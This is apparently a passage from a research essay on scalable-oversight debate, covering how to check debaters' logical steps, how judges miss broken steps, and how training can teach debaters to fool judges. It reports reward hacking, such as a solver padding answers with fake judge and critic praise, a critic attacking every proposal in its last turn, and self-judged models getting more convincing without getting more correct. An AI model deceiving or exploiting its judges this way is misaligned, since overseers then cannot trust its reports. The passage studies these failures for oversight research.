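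Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, gave the wrong verdict. They attributed 11 of these verdicts to the judge's errors in logic and one to poor debating by the side with the correct answer. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. This is useful evidence, but 12 transcripts is a very small sample (the 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 12 runs from about 65% to 99%). Because all 12 verdicts were wrong, we already know that the winning arguments were invalid. Reading these debates can't tell us whether the winners argued validly when the verdict was correct, which is the more interesting question.

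In the same experiment, the consultant argued every consultancy question twice, once for each answer, so a checker could have compared how one model argues for a true and a false conclusion from the same premises. Comparing consultants with debaters would also have shown whether models make fewer invalid steps when an opponent can point them out.

For each turn, the debater wrote four versions of its speech, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive one. If the researchers kept the rejected versions, running a checker on both the rejected and chosen ones would be an even better test, because it would show directly whether selecting for persuasiveness favours valid arguments, fallacious ones or neither. Judges were not substantially less accurate when the debater wrote only one version, and cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy either. The lack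 of effect from cutting rounds could mean that the later rounds added no new valid rebuttals, or that they did and the judge ignored them.

The results would still apply only to debaters not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues note that their models had been trained to be honest, which may have made it harder to argue for the wrong answer.

No published study appears to have used an exact checker to test every step of judged, adversarial debates. The share of correct verdicts in which the winning argument is invalid is therefore unknown, even on problems where a program could measure it.

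### Cooperative debates on logic puzzles

The closest substitute comes from a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. The models have no assigned sides, can change their minds, and normally have no judge. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied such discussions using puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The models have to work out who is who from the players' statements and a hint.

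Three models usually took part. Each first proposed a full solution, then the group discussed one player at a time, and every model could revise its solution after each discussion. The share of correct majority-vote solutions rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four players and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. A stronger model could break ties in the final vote, so the individual scores are a cleaner measure of the discussion's effect. They rose from 35% to 77% with four players and from 23% to 45% with eight.

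However, the models often deferred to the majority. When most of the group was wrong about a player, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right role in 34% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6% in one team. When the majority was right, every model ended up right in more than 97% of cases. A group that agrees on the correct answer may therefore include members who just copied it.

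Wu and colleagues tested whether good reasons made a difference by having DeepSeek-R1 rate, from 1 to 4, the models' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with each other. They classed behaviour as rational if the model followed reasons rated 3 or 4, whether its own or another model's. Rational behaviour led to the correct role more than 90% of the time and irrational behaviour less than 55%, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

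This does not prove that valid arguments lead to correct answers, because only the puzzle solutions are exact and the ratings are one model's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 could also see the correct solution when it assigned the ratings. Its instructions reserve the top mark for disagreement for models that correctly identify another debater's error, which is hard to separate from being right about the answer. A model that follows highly rated reasons is therefore likely to reach the correct role partly because of how the ratings work.

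Knowing the answer could also make a grader more forgiving of bad reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that a valid final answer can distort a model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

An exact check of each step was feasible. Each player has one of three roles, so a puzzle with nine players has 3^9 = 19,683 possible assignments, which a program can go through almost instantly. To test a step, the program would keep the assignments in which the stated reasons are true and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them.

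One of the study's puzzles shows what a cited-premise check would catch. Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of the two is telling the truth. A fourth player, Peter, makes a more complicated statement, and the hint is that there is exactly one spy. Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so Olivia must be lying. Suppose a model now argues, "Olivia is lying, so she is a knave." That conclusion follows from the full puzzle, so the step would pass a provability check. But a lying player could also be the spy, and ruling that out requires Peter's statement. A cited-premise check would reject the step because the reason given is insufficient.

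## Whether judges notice a broken step

A checker can label every step in a debate, but the labels don't show whether the judge noticed a bad one. To find out, an experimenter can break one step of a valid argument, keep everything else the same, and compare the judge's responses to the two versions.

### Breaking one step

This example adds the premises "Fae is a mammal" and "Max is a cat" to the problem about Fae. A valid speech for the correct answer is "Fae is a cat, and every cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous." Each edit below changes only the first sentence, which has fifteen words in every version.

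| Edit | First sentence after the edit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invented premise | Fae is a mammal, and every mammal is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. | The problem contains no such rule |
| Reversed rule | Fae is a mammal, and every carnivore is a mammal, so Fae is a carnivore. | The rule is genuine but runs the other way |
| Dropped link | Fae is a cat, and that alone settles the matter, so Fae is a carnivore. | The rule about cats is missing |
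| Changed entity | Max is a cat, and every cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. | The fact is about the wrong animal |
| Irrelevant quotation | Fae is a cat, and every rodent is a mammal, so Fae is a carnivore. | The rule is genuine but has nothing to do with cats |

After each of the last four edits, everything the speech asserts about Fae, Max and the categories is still true, so a provability check would pass all four speeches. Only a cited-premise check catches the fault. A judge who solves the problem privately is likely to miss the fault too, because someone who already knows that Fae is a carnivore has little reason to look closely at the argument for it. Experimenters should report results for each edit separately, since a checker that fills in small gaps would also pass the dropped link and the irrelevant quotation.

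All of these speeches defend the correct answer, because no fully valid argument for the wrong answer exists. A judge told to pick the correct answer can therefore spot the fault and still be right to pick A's side. To learn whether the judge spotted the fault, the experimenter needs to ask a second question, such as which step, if any, doesn't follow from the reasons given for it.

Judges can avoid adopting an error without pointing it out. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as court judges received material from counsel that contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). But they named and corrected it just 9% of the time under the ordinary prompt, and 25% of the time when the prompt told them this was their duty. The paper notes that the low adoption rate doesn't prove that the judges checked the record, because they may have remembered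 the case.

Even a small edit to a speech can make a sentence sound odd for reasons unrelated to logic, so it is cleaner to leave the speech alone and change the problem. Suppose the premise "No carnivore is herbivorous" becomes "No cat is herbivorous". The speech now relies on an invented rule, but its conclusion that Fae is not herbivorous is still true. If the judge accepts the speech less often, its length, tone and format can't be the reason. The new problem is slightly easier because its proof takes one step instead of two, so the experimenter should also measure how often the judge solves each version without hearing any speech.

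*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses matched pairs to test judges of reasoning about images. Each pair contains a sound response to a fairly easy question and a copy with one inserted error but the same correct final answer. The judge should prefer the sound response. This is a useful test, but seeing both versions makes the task easier, because the error must be where they differ. A debate judge normally sees only one version, so a model should judge the two in separate sessions, and a human judge should see only one of them.

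### Controls

A difference between the two versions could still have causes other than validity, and each needs its own control:

- **Speaker order.** A judge may favour whoever speaks first or last, so each debate should run in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this with all their debates.
- **Harmless edits.** Some pairs should differ only by a change that breaks nothing, such as "all cats are carnivores" for "every cat is a carnivore". If the judge accepts these edited speeches less often too, it is reacting to the wording.
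- **Category names.** A judge may accept "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore" from general knowledge. With "Fae is a zumpus, so Fae is a dumpus", it has to look for the rule. A judge who catches dropped links only when the names are invented is relying on prior belief. PrOntoQA's scrambled names test for the opposite mistake, in which the judge rejects a valid step because its conclusion sounds false.
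- **Fluency.** Each speech should exist in a plain and a fluent version. It is safer to write the fluent version while the argument is still valid and break it afterwards, because a model asked to polish a broken argument may silently repair it.

The opponent's speech should also stay the same within a pair. If the opponent never mentions the broken step, the experiment tests whether the judge notices it unaided. If the opponent objects to the step, the same objection is true when the step is broken and false when it is valid, so the experiment tests whether the judge can tell true objections from false ones, a separate ability that debate mostly depends on.

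### Separating fluency from validity

Suppose an experimenter prepares four versions of the correct side's speech for each of 200 problems and asks a judge, in separate sessions, whether every step follows. This hypothetical table shows how many speeches the judge accepts:

| Style | Valid | One broken step | Effect of breaking a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 150 (75%) | 108 (54%) | −21 points |
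| Fluent | 170 (85%) | 136 (68%) | −17 points |
| Effect of fluency | +10 points | +14 points | |

Each row holds style constant and shows the effect of validity. Each column holds validity constant and shows the effect of style.

Because the speeches come in pairs, the confidence interval depends on how often the judge treats the two members of a pair differently. Suppose that with plain speeches the judge accepts only the valid version in 52 problems and only the broken version in 10, and gives both versions the same answer in the other 138. Then:

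difference = (52 − 10)/200 = 21 points

standard error = √(52 + 10 − 42²/200)/200 ≈ 3.6 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 to 28 points. The judge does respond to validity.

Suppose the judge accepts only the fluent version of a broken speech in 40 problems and only the plain version in 12. The same formula puts the effect of fluency at 14 points, with an interval of about 7 to 21. This judge therefore accepts more broken arguments when they are written fluently.

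It is less clear whether fluency makes the judge worse at telling valid speeches from broken ones. The gap between them shrinks from 21 points to 17, but a change of 4 points is well within the uncertainty. Percentages are also awkward to compare when one pair is closer to 100% than the other. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, deals with this by separating the judge's ability to discriminate from its general willingness to accept. Let H be the share of valid speeches the judge accepts and F the share of broken ones, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

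discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means that the judge is more willing to accept anything. For plain speeches, d′ is 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57 and c is −0.39. For fluent speeches, d′ is 1.04 − 0.47 = 0.57 and c is −0.75. In this example, fluency makes the judge more lenient but doesn't change its ability to discriminate. Stricter instructions might correct leniency, but they wouldn't help a judge who can't detect broken steps.

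### Fallacies and plausible explanations

Early work on this question had few of these controls. Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, had GPT-3.5 try to persuade GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 of 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether declawing cats should be illegal. In one condition it argued in the ordinary way. In another, a helper model rewrote its replies to include fallacies, such as personal attacks, false dilemmas and false information. GPT-3.5 came to agree with 29% of the claims after ordinary arguments and 37% after fallacious ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 37% and 67%. (The paper's headline is that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these averages give about 28% and 81%.)

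To test whether simply having a helper explained the difference, a third condition used a helper told to make the arguments fair and valid. Having a helper didn't explain the difference for GPT-4. The fallacious helper succeeded where the fair one failed on 28% of claims, and the reverse happened on less than 1%.

This was reasonable evidence that models of the time were easy to mislead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of invalid reasoning. The fallacious helper could change an argument's length, tone and supposed facts along with its logic. The claims also have no agreed answers, so a model that changed its answer wasn't necessarily wrong to do so.

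A recent study controls the comparison much better, though it uses images instead of proofs. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. A short justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning by 13.8.

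The rate at which judges rejected correct answers also fell by about 11 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, and an experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed most of the effect. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved towards acceptance by about 0.4, with no clear change in average discriminability. The hypothetical table shows the same pattern.

Cai and colleagues also tested two control explanations. Generic text that could accompany any answer made judges slightly more likely to reject, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much more likely to. So the judges read the explanations and responded to whether the text supported the answer, but they were much less careful about whether the image supported the text. A debate judge might similarly check that a speech is coherent without checking it against the premises.

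Deliberate persuasion misled judges no more than a plain justification did. It lowered rejections of wrong answers by 12.5 points, and across 41 persuasion techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect. This suggests that asking debaters to write plainly would not protect the judge much. When judges saw an explanation, the open-source models' rejections of wrong answers fell by about 20 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers.

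A tendency to accept also appears in text-only judging. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, reports that its three best judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting incorrect solutions. That share depends partly on how many solutions were incorrect, so it is weaker evidence of bias than a matched comparison would be.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

Unlike these judges, a debate judge may hear about the error from someone else. Elasky and colleagues tested whether this helps, using five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The stronger model in each pair played both proposer and critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

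The judges were scored by macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Their written reasoning was also reviewed to see whether it worked through the problem or just summarised what the participants had said. The last two columns show how often judges worked through the problem themselves when they reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
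|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so debate helped by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. The small differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In those pairings, the judges checked less after a critic had spoken and reported the criticism as testimony.

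Macro-F1 can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose 60% of the proposed solutions are correct. A judge who accepts everything has a macro-F1 of 0.375, and a judge who flips a coin has about 0.49. Debate could therefore appear to help just by making the judge accept fewer solutions. The error rates suggest that it also improved judgement. Where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while false rejections stayed roughly flat. A judge who had only become more suspicious would also have rejected more correct solutions.

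Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain either. On the programming problems, judges still did worse with two independent consultants than with a debate. The whole improvement came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

It is harder to say whether the judges noticed the errors themselves. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge could achieve that by checking each criticism carefully or by copying the critic's opinion. The high rates of checking favour the first explanation, but those rates cover only correct verdicts, and a model can write a derivation to support a conclusion it has already reached.

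A more direct test would be to show a judge the same solution in two sessions, once with a true objection and once with a false one of similar length and tone. A judge who checks the objections should reject the solution only when the objection is true.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The critics were also free to agree with the proposer and were not trained to win, so the results don't show how judges cope with debaters who have learned to exploit them.

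### Finding the actual flaw

A judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. Testing for this requires arguments whose errors are already known, which are rare in debate research. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that among the tasks Kenton and colleagues used in 2024, only PrOntoQA had such arguments. The paper introduces five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with errors that experts marked or checked.

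In the mathematical dataset, Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 inserted an error into each of 95 correct solutions, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Each original solution and its altered version are close to a matched pair, although the inserted error usually changed the later steps and the answer too. For GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer. Experts then rewrote most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

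Each model had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify the error. A Claude model decided whether its description of the error matched the expert's. The table shows the best result on each task in the 2026 version by Recchia and colleagues, which tests newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The F1 and accuracy columns use different scales, so the difference between them means little.

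| Dataset | What the model had to judge | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the error (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions with an inserted error | 0.87 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Subtly misleading science solutions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Meta Python650 | Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
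| Alt Meta Python650 | Arguments with the right verdict but bad reasons | Not tested | 40% |

The last row is the closest to Debater A. Each argument in this set reaches the correct conclusion about whether a program works, but through faulty reasoning. Even the best model identified the marked fault only 40% of the time. (The interval printed beside this figure belongs to another dataset. With 294 arguments, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 35% to 46%.) Recchia and colleagues read the failures and found that both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion.

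Some of the difficulty may come from the scoring. A human programmer matched the marked fault only 26% of the time. An argument can have several faults, but the scoring compares the model's explanation with only one annotator's, so a model that finds a different real fault may get no credit. A checker on a synthetic proof task avoids this problem because it can test whether any step the judge names is invalid.

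Models also missed errors that they could find with more help. On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3 identified the first error 79% of the time when it could see a correct solution next to the flawed one, compared with 69% for the best model without one. A debate opponent who presents a correct proof may therefore help the judge find the flaw in the other speech, even without pointing it out.

### Locating the first wrong step

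Models look better at finding errors when tested on mathematics than on logic. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first wrong step in 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. A model had to name that step or say that the solution had no errors. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it can't score well by always objecting or always accepting.

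Of the problems in this set, the deductive ones are the most similar to those in PrOntoQA. The table compares scores on them with scores on ProcessBench, which tests the same skill in mathematics. "Extended" means the model could reason at length before answering.

| Model | ProcessBench | Deductive logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extended | 80.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 48.3 |
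| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended | 84.4 | 50.1 |

Logic may not be the only reason for the gap. The deductive solutions average 21 steps, compared with about seven in ProcessBench, so there are more places to go wrong. The human annotators also disagreed at first on some of the deductive solutions, and ended up unanimous on only 76%. Difficulty lowers scores within mathematics too. One specialised error-finding model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the recent olympiad-level problems that Pandit and colleagues collected.

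A judge can score low by rejecting sound steps as well as by missing broken ones. In solutions whose first error was a logical one, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning blamed an earlier, sound step 44% of the time and failed to flag the real error only 16.5% of the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 25.6% and 22.8%. A judge like GPT-5.5 would catch many broken steps but would also penalize an honest debater for errors that weren't there. A matched-pair experiment therefore needs the valid speeches as much as the broken ones, because without them a judge who objects to everything would look excellent.

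The most direct evidence on formal steps comes from *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which generates logic problems with several known proofs. It compares model judges with a system that translates each step into logic and passes it to a theorem prover. The best version of the prover-based system agreed with human labels on 98.8% of steps. The three model judges agreed on 77% to 87%, although they had reference proofs to compare against, unlike the prover-based system.

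In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model dropped a link from its own proof. The problem has a rule that anything both operational and equipped with dispensers is controlled. The proof cited the facts that something was operational and had dispensers, left out the rule, and concluded that it was controlled. The prover rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a habit of filling in missing premises. The judges' answer is defensible under a provability check, since the rule is in the problem, but wrong under a cited-premise check. If debate judges have the same habit, they will often miss the last four edits in the table about Fae, where the conclusion of the broken step is true.

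The paper also has an example of the opposite mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected a valid step that combined an "either/or" premise with two rules leading to the same conclusion, although the prover accepted it. Debaters who combine several inferences into one step may therefore lose credit for valid arguments, especially if the opponent calls that step a gap.

### People as judges

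People may differ from models here, but the best recent comparison, by Carro and colleagues, used claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, rather than proofs. Human judges improved after debate, while model judges had mixed results. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic, so they could measure how often debate corrected a judge and how often it misled one. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict.

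On such topics, a judge can improve by learning facts from the debaters, without detecting any invalid inferences. In a PrOntoQA debate, the judge already has every premise, so the debaters have no new facts to add. People's advantage might therefore shrink or disappear on proofs, particularly long ones that are tedious to check. Giving people and models the same matched pairs would show whether it does.

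## Giving the check to judges or using it in training

If neither the debaters nor the judge see the checker's labels, the checker only measures the arguments. An experimenter could also show the labels to the judge in the hope of better verdicts, but a correct verdict may then be due to the labels rather than the debate. The labels could also be added to the debaters' reward to encourage better arguments, though a high pass rate may then only mean that the debaters have learned what the checker accepts.

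### Fact checks that misled the judge

No published study appears to have given debate judges an exact check of inferences. One small experiment gave them a check of facts, and a few checks made their verdicts worse.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to describe three fictional continents, then generated 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one alliance's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The debaters could read the continent's description, but the judge could not. The judge was either the same 70B model or an 8B model. It could submit a limited number of assertions to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model, which looked them up and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

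| Fact checks allowed | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| One | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| Two | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| Five | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| Twenty (39 debates) | 0.0% | Not tested |

With two checks, the 70B judge made about 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6. The 0% in the last row comes from only 39 debates. Even at the original rate of 1.9%, we would expect fewer than one wrong verdict in that many debates, so twenty checks may be no better than none. They do seem better than two, because at the two-check rate of 9.4%, the chance of no wrong verdicts in 39 debates is only about 2%.

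The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the oracle told the judge that a true or roughly true statement from the honest side was false. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no".

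About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes had another cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, received a "yes", and took this as a reason to prefer that side's answer.

### What step labels would add

An exact checker would prevent most of the wrong oracle answers on a synthetic proof task, because a solver would distinguish "not addressed" from "no". Mistakes in translating the speech would remain.

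The check would also help when a debater cites a true but irrelevant fact. A fact check confirms Debater B's rule that every rodent is a mammal, and a careless judge may credit B for it. A cited-premise check also shows that "Fae is a rodent" does not follow from that rule.

But the judge could still draw the wrong conclusion from correct labels. If it can check only one inference, it might choose B's last, which follows from the lines before it. It might also be impressed by "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal", where each step follows once the checker fills in the rules, but none shows whether Fae is herbivorous. And questions like the one about the blockade can't be answered by deduction. The honest side pointed out that iron production had overtaken the old bronze output, which is relevant but doesn't prove that the economy grew stronger. A logic checker would reject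 both sides' arguments.

Giving the judge too much information would also be a problem, because it could then ignore the debate. A provability label on a debater's final line reveals the answer. So does a label marking an argument as fully valid, since no wrong answer has a fully valid argument. In the hypothetical 200 debates above, the correct side argued validly in 130. A judge that could see which speeches were fully valid would get all 130 right without reading them. If it still got 40 of the other 70 right, verdict accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, and the whole increase would come from the checker.

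A better experiment would give the judge only local findings, such as "this claim does not follow from the reasons given", and withhold provability labels and overall scores. A second group of judges should see the labels without the speeches, to measure how much judges can infer from the labels alone. A third should see some deliberately false labels. Some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested treated a critic's disagreement as evidence without checking whether it was right, and judges may be even less suspicious of a program.

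### Training debaters to persuade a judge

Experimenters usually track changes in the debaters' behaviour during training through rewards and final answers. If the checker isn't part of the reward, they could also use it to see whether the arguments themselves are getting better.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the correct answers.

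The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers care more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Both the judge's performance and accuracy stayed stable when a critic was included. This depended on the word limit, because critics without one had won almost every debate by length alone.

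One transcript from the training without a critic shows how the solver fooled the judge. In the problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. The solver had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, knowing only that the secretary had typed letter 8 by lunch. It reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could remain, that letter 9 then goes on top, and that the secretary types the whole pile, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. It then added imaginary comments in which the critic finds no flaws and the judge praises the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

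The mistake is the step about letter 9. It could arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters, or the secretary could have finished it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent from it, so the correct count is

Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704, with k running from 0 to 7.

A program that tested each inference would reject that step no matter how many compliments surrounded it. By 30% of the way through this training, about 90% of the solver's outputs contained text impersonating the judge or the critic.

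The answer key catches this error too, because 128 is wrong. Step checks would reveal more about solutions with correct answers, which the accuracy measure counts as successes even when the reasoning is flawed. The solver still took shortcuts late in training with a critic, so the number of valid solutions could have fallen while accuracy held steady. It could also have risen, because the critic often won votes by pointing out steps that the solver had skipped.

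Checking the objections would be just as informative. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded, even though about three in four solutions had the right answer. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained it to attack them. Many of its objections must have been false or irrelevant to the answer, but we can't tell how many from the published measures.

Kenton and colleagues tried having the solver write in numbered steps from the start, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

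Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project, in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose under every protocol. Training with a critic beat training on the judge's opinion alone, though it did not match training on the correct answers. (The curves come from a single random seed.)

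Meanwhile, the critic learned to criticize every proposal as incomplete or inadequate. In debates with four turns, it first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct proposals. The proposals improved anyway, presumably because better ones were still more likely to be accepted.

That training run looked successful by the proposer's accuracy, but the judge's accuracy fell, and the researchers had to read transcripts to find out why. A checker could have compared each of the critic's claims that something was missing with the steps of the proposal, and flagged the critic for contradicting its own first turn.

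Training the critic may not be necessary. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference.

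If that held in real training, experimenters could leave the critic untrained and so avoid teaching it to mislead. But the experiment used only 28 questions, and selecting among samples can't reproduce habits that a model develops across thousands of problems. Kenton and colleagues also found in preliminary runs that debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one.

### Self-play without an opponent

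A model can learn to fool a judge even when the judge is a copy of itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics using only their own verdicts on their answers. The models had to answer briefly, which kept their accuracy low. In the main experiment, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

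Let a be the share of correct answers, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM ≤ 1 − a.

The judge can overstate a model's performance by at most the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that is nearly always right can therefore gain little by cheating, and the danger is greatest on problems it usually fails.

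Zhou measured accuracy against answers that the judge never saw, so the experiment already had the kind of independent measure that a debate checker could provide. Step checks would have added detail about how the model misled the judge. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter and cleanly structured but still contained bad arithmetic. A program that tested each calculation could have located those errors and checked whether the correct answers came from valid working.

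Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, a fourth model that had taken no part in training also accepted more wrong answers, with the rate rising from 56% to 85%.

The judge did improve when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was assessing. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. However, it could solve 93% of these problems by itself. On harder programming problems, the same rule made the weakest judge worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Such a judge needs independent evidence. A step checker could provide some, because it doesn't need the answer and doesn't have to consider how convincing the speech is.

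### Rewarding valid steps

The obvious next use of the check is to reward debaters in training for steps that pass. Several studies have done this for models reasoning alone, with encouraging results. Chen and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one that also earned reward for formally checked steps. Both answered more than 90% of the hard ProverQA problems correctly, but a GPT model rated the reasoning sound in 22% of cases for the first model and 76% for the second. The GPT model was not the program that supplied the reward, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from learning to exploit that program, although a tidier format may have influenced the ratings. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which trains models to state the premises, conclusion and logical rule of every step, also reports better answers and more verifiable reasoning across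 four models.

A debater has a motive that these models lacked, because an invalid step may win the debate. Suppose the reward is W + λV, where W is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, V is the share of lines that contain no mistake of their own, and λ is the weight on validity. B's fallacious speech has four good lines out of five. Say that it wins 40% of the time, and that a speech consisting only of genuine quotations wins 10% of the time. The fallacy pays better whenever

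0.4 + 0.8λ > 0.1 + λ,

which means whenever λ is below 1.5. If B adds fifteen more quotations without changing the chance of winning, 19 of 20 lines are good, and the fallacy pays until λ reaches 6. Padding makes the penalty for a bad step almost disappear. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* counters this by rewarding steps that add something new and penalising uninformative ones.

Setting V to 1 only when a speech has no mistakes would also stop the padding, and any λ above 0.3 would then deter the fallacy. But B was assigned the wrong answer and can't defend it validly, so its best strategy might be to recite premises and lose. That would be fine if the goal were valid speeches, but less useful for testing whether a judge can resist a determined opponent. Rewarding validity fits better with protocols that let debaters choose their answers.

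Debaters could also move their persuasion into text that the checker doesn't process. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) saw something similar in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, where they trained a model to solve mathematics problems with the logic language Prolog. When they rewarded only correctness, the model reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog just for the final calculation. Rewarding symbolic structure led it to write programs that a person could fully audit, but its accuracy fell. A debater rewarded for a valid formal proof might similarly attach the proof to a misleading speech, or phrase its worst claims as rhetorical questions that the parser skips.

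### How training finds the checker's gaps

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to this one, but without the debate. A small model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. Because there were only 124,416 possible requests, a program could check exactly which features were relevant. The researchers trained the model on various flawed checks and used this exact check only to measure the results.

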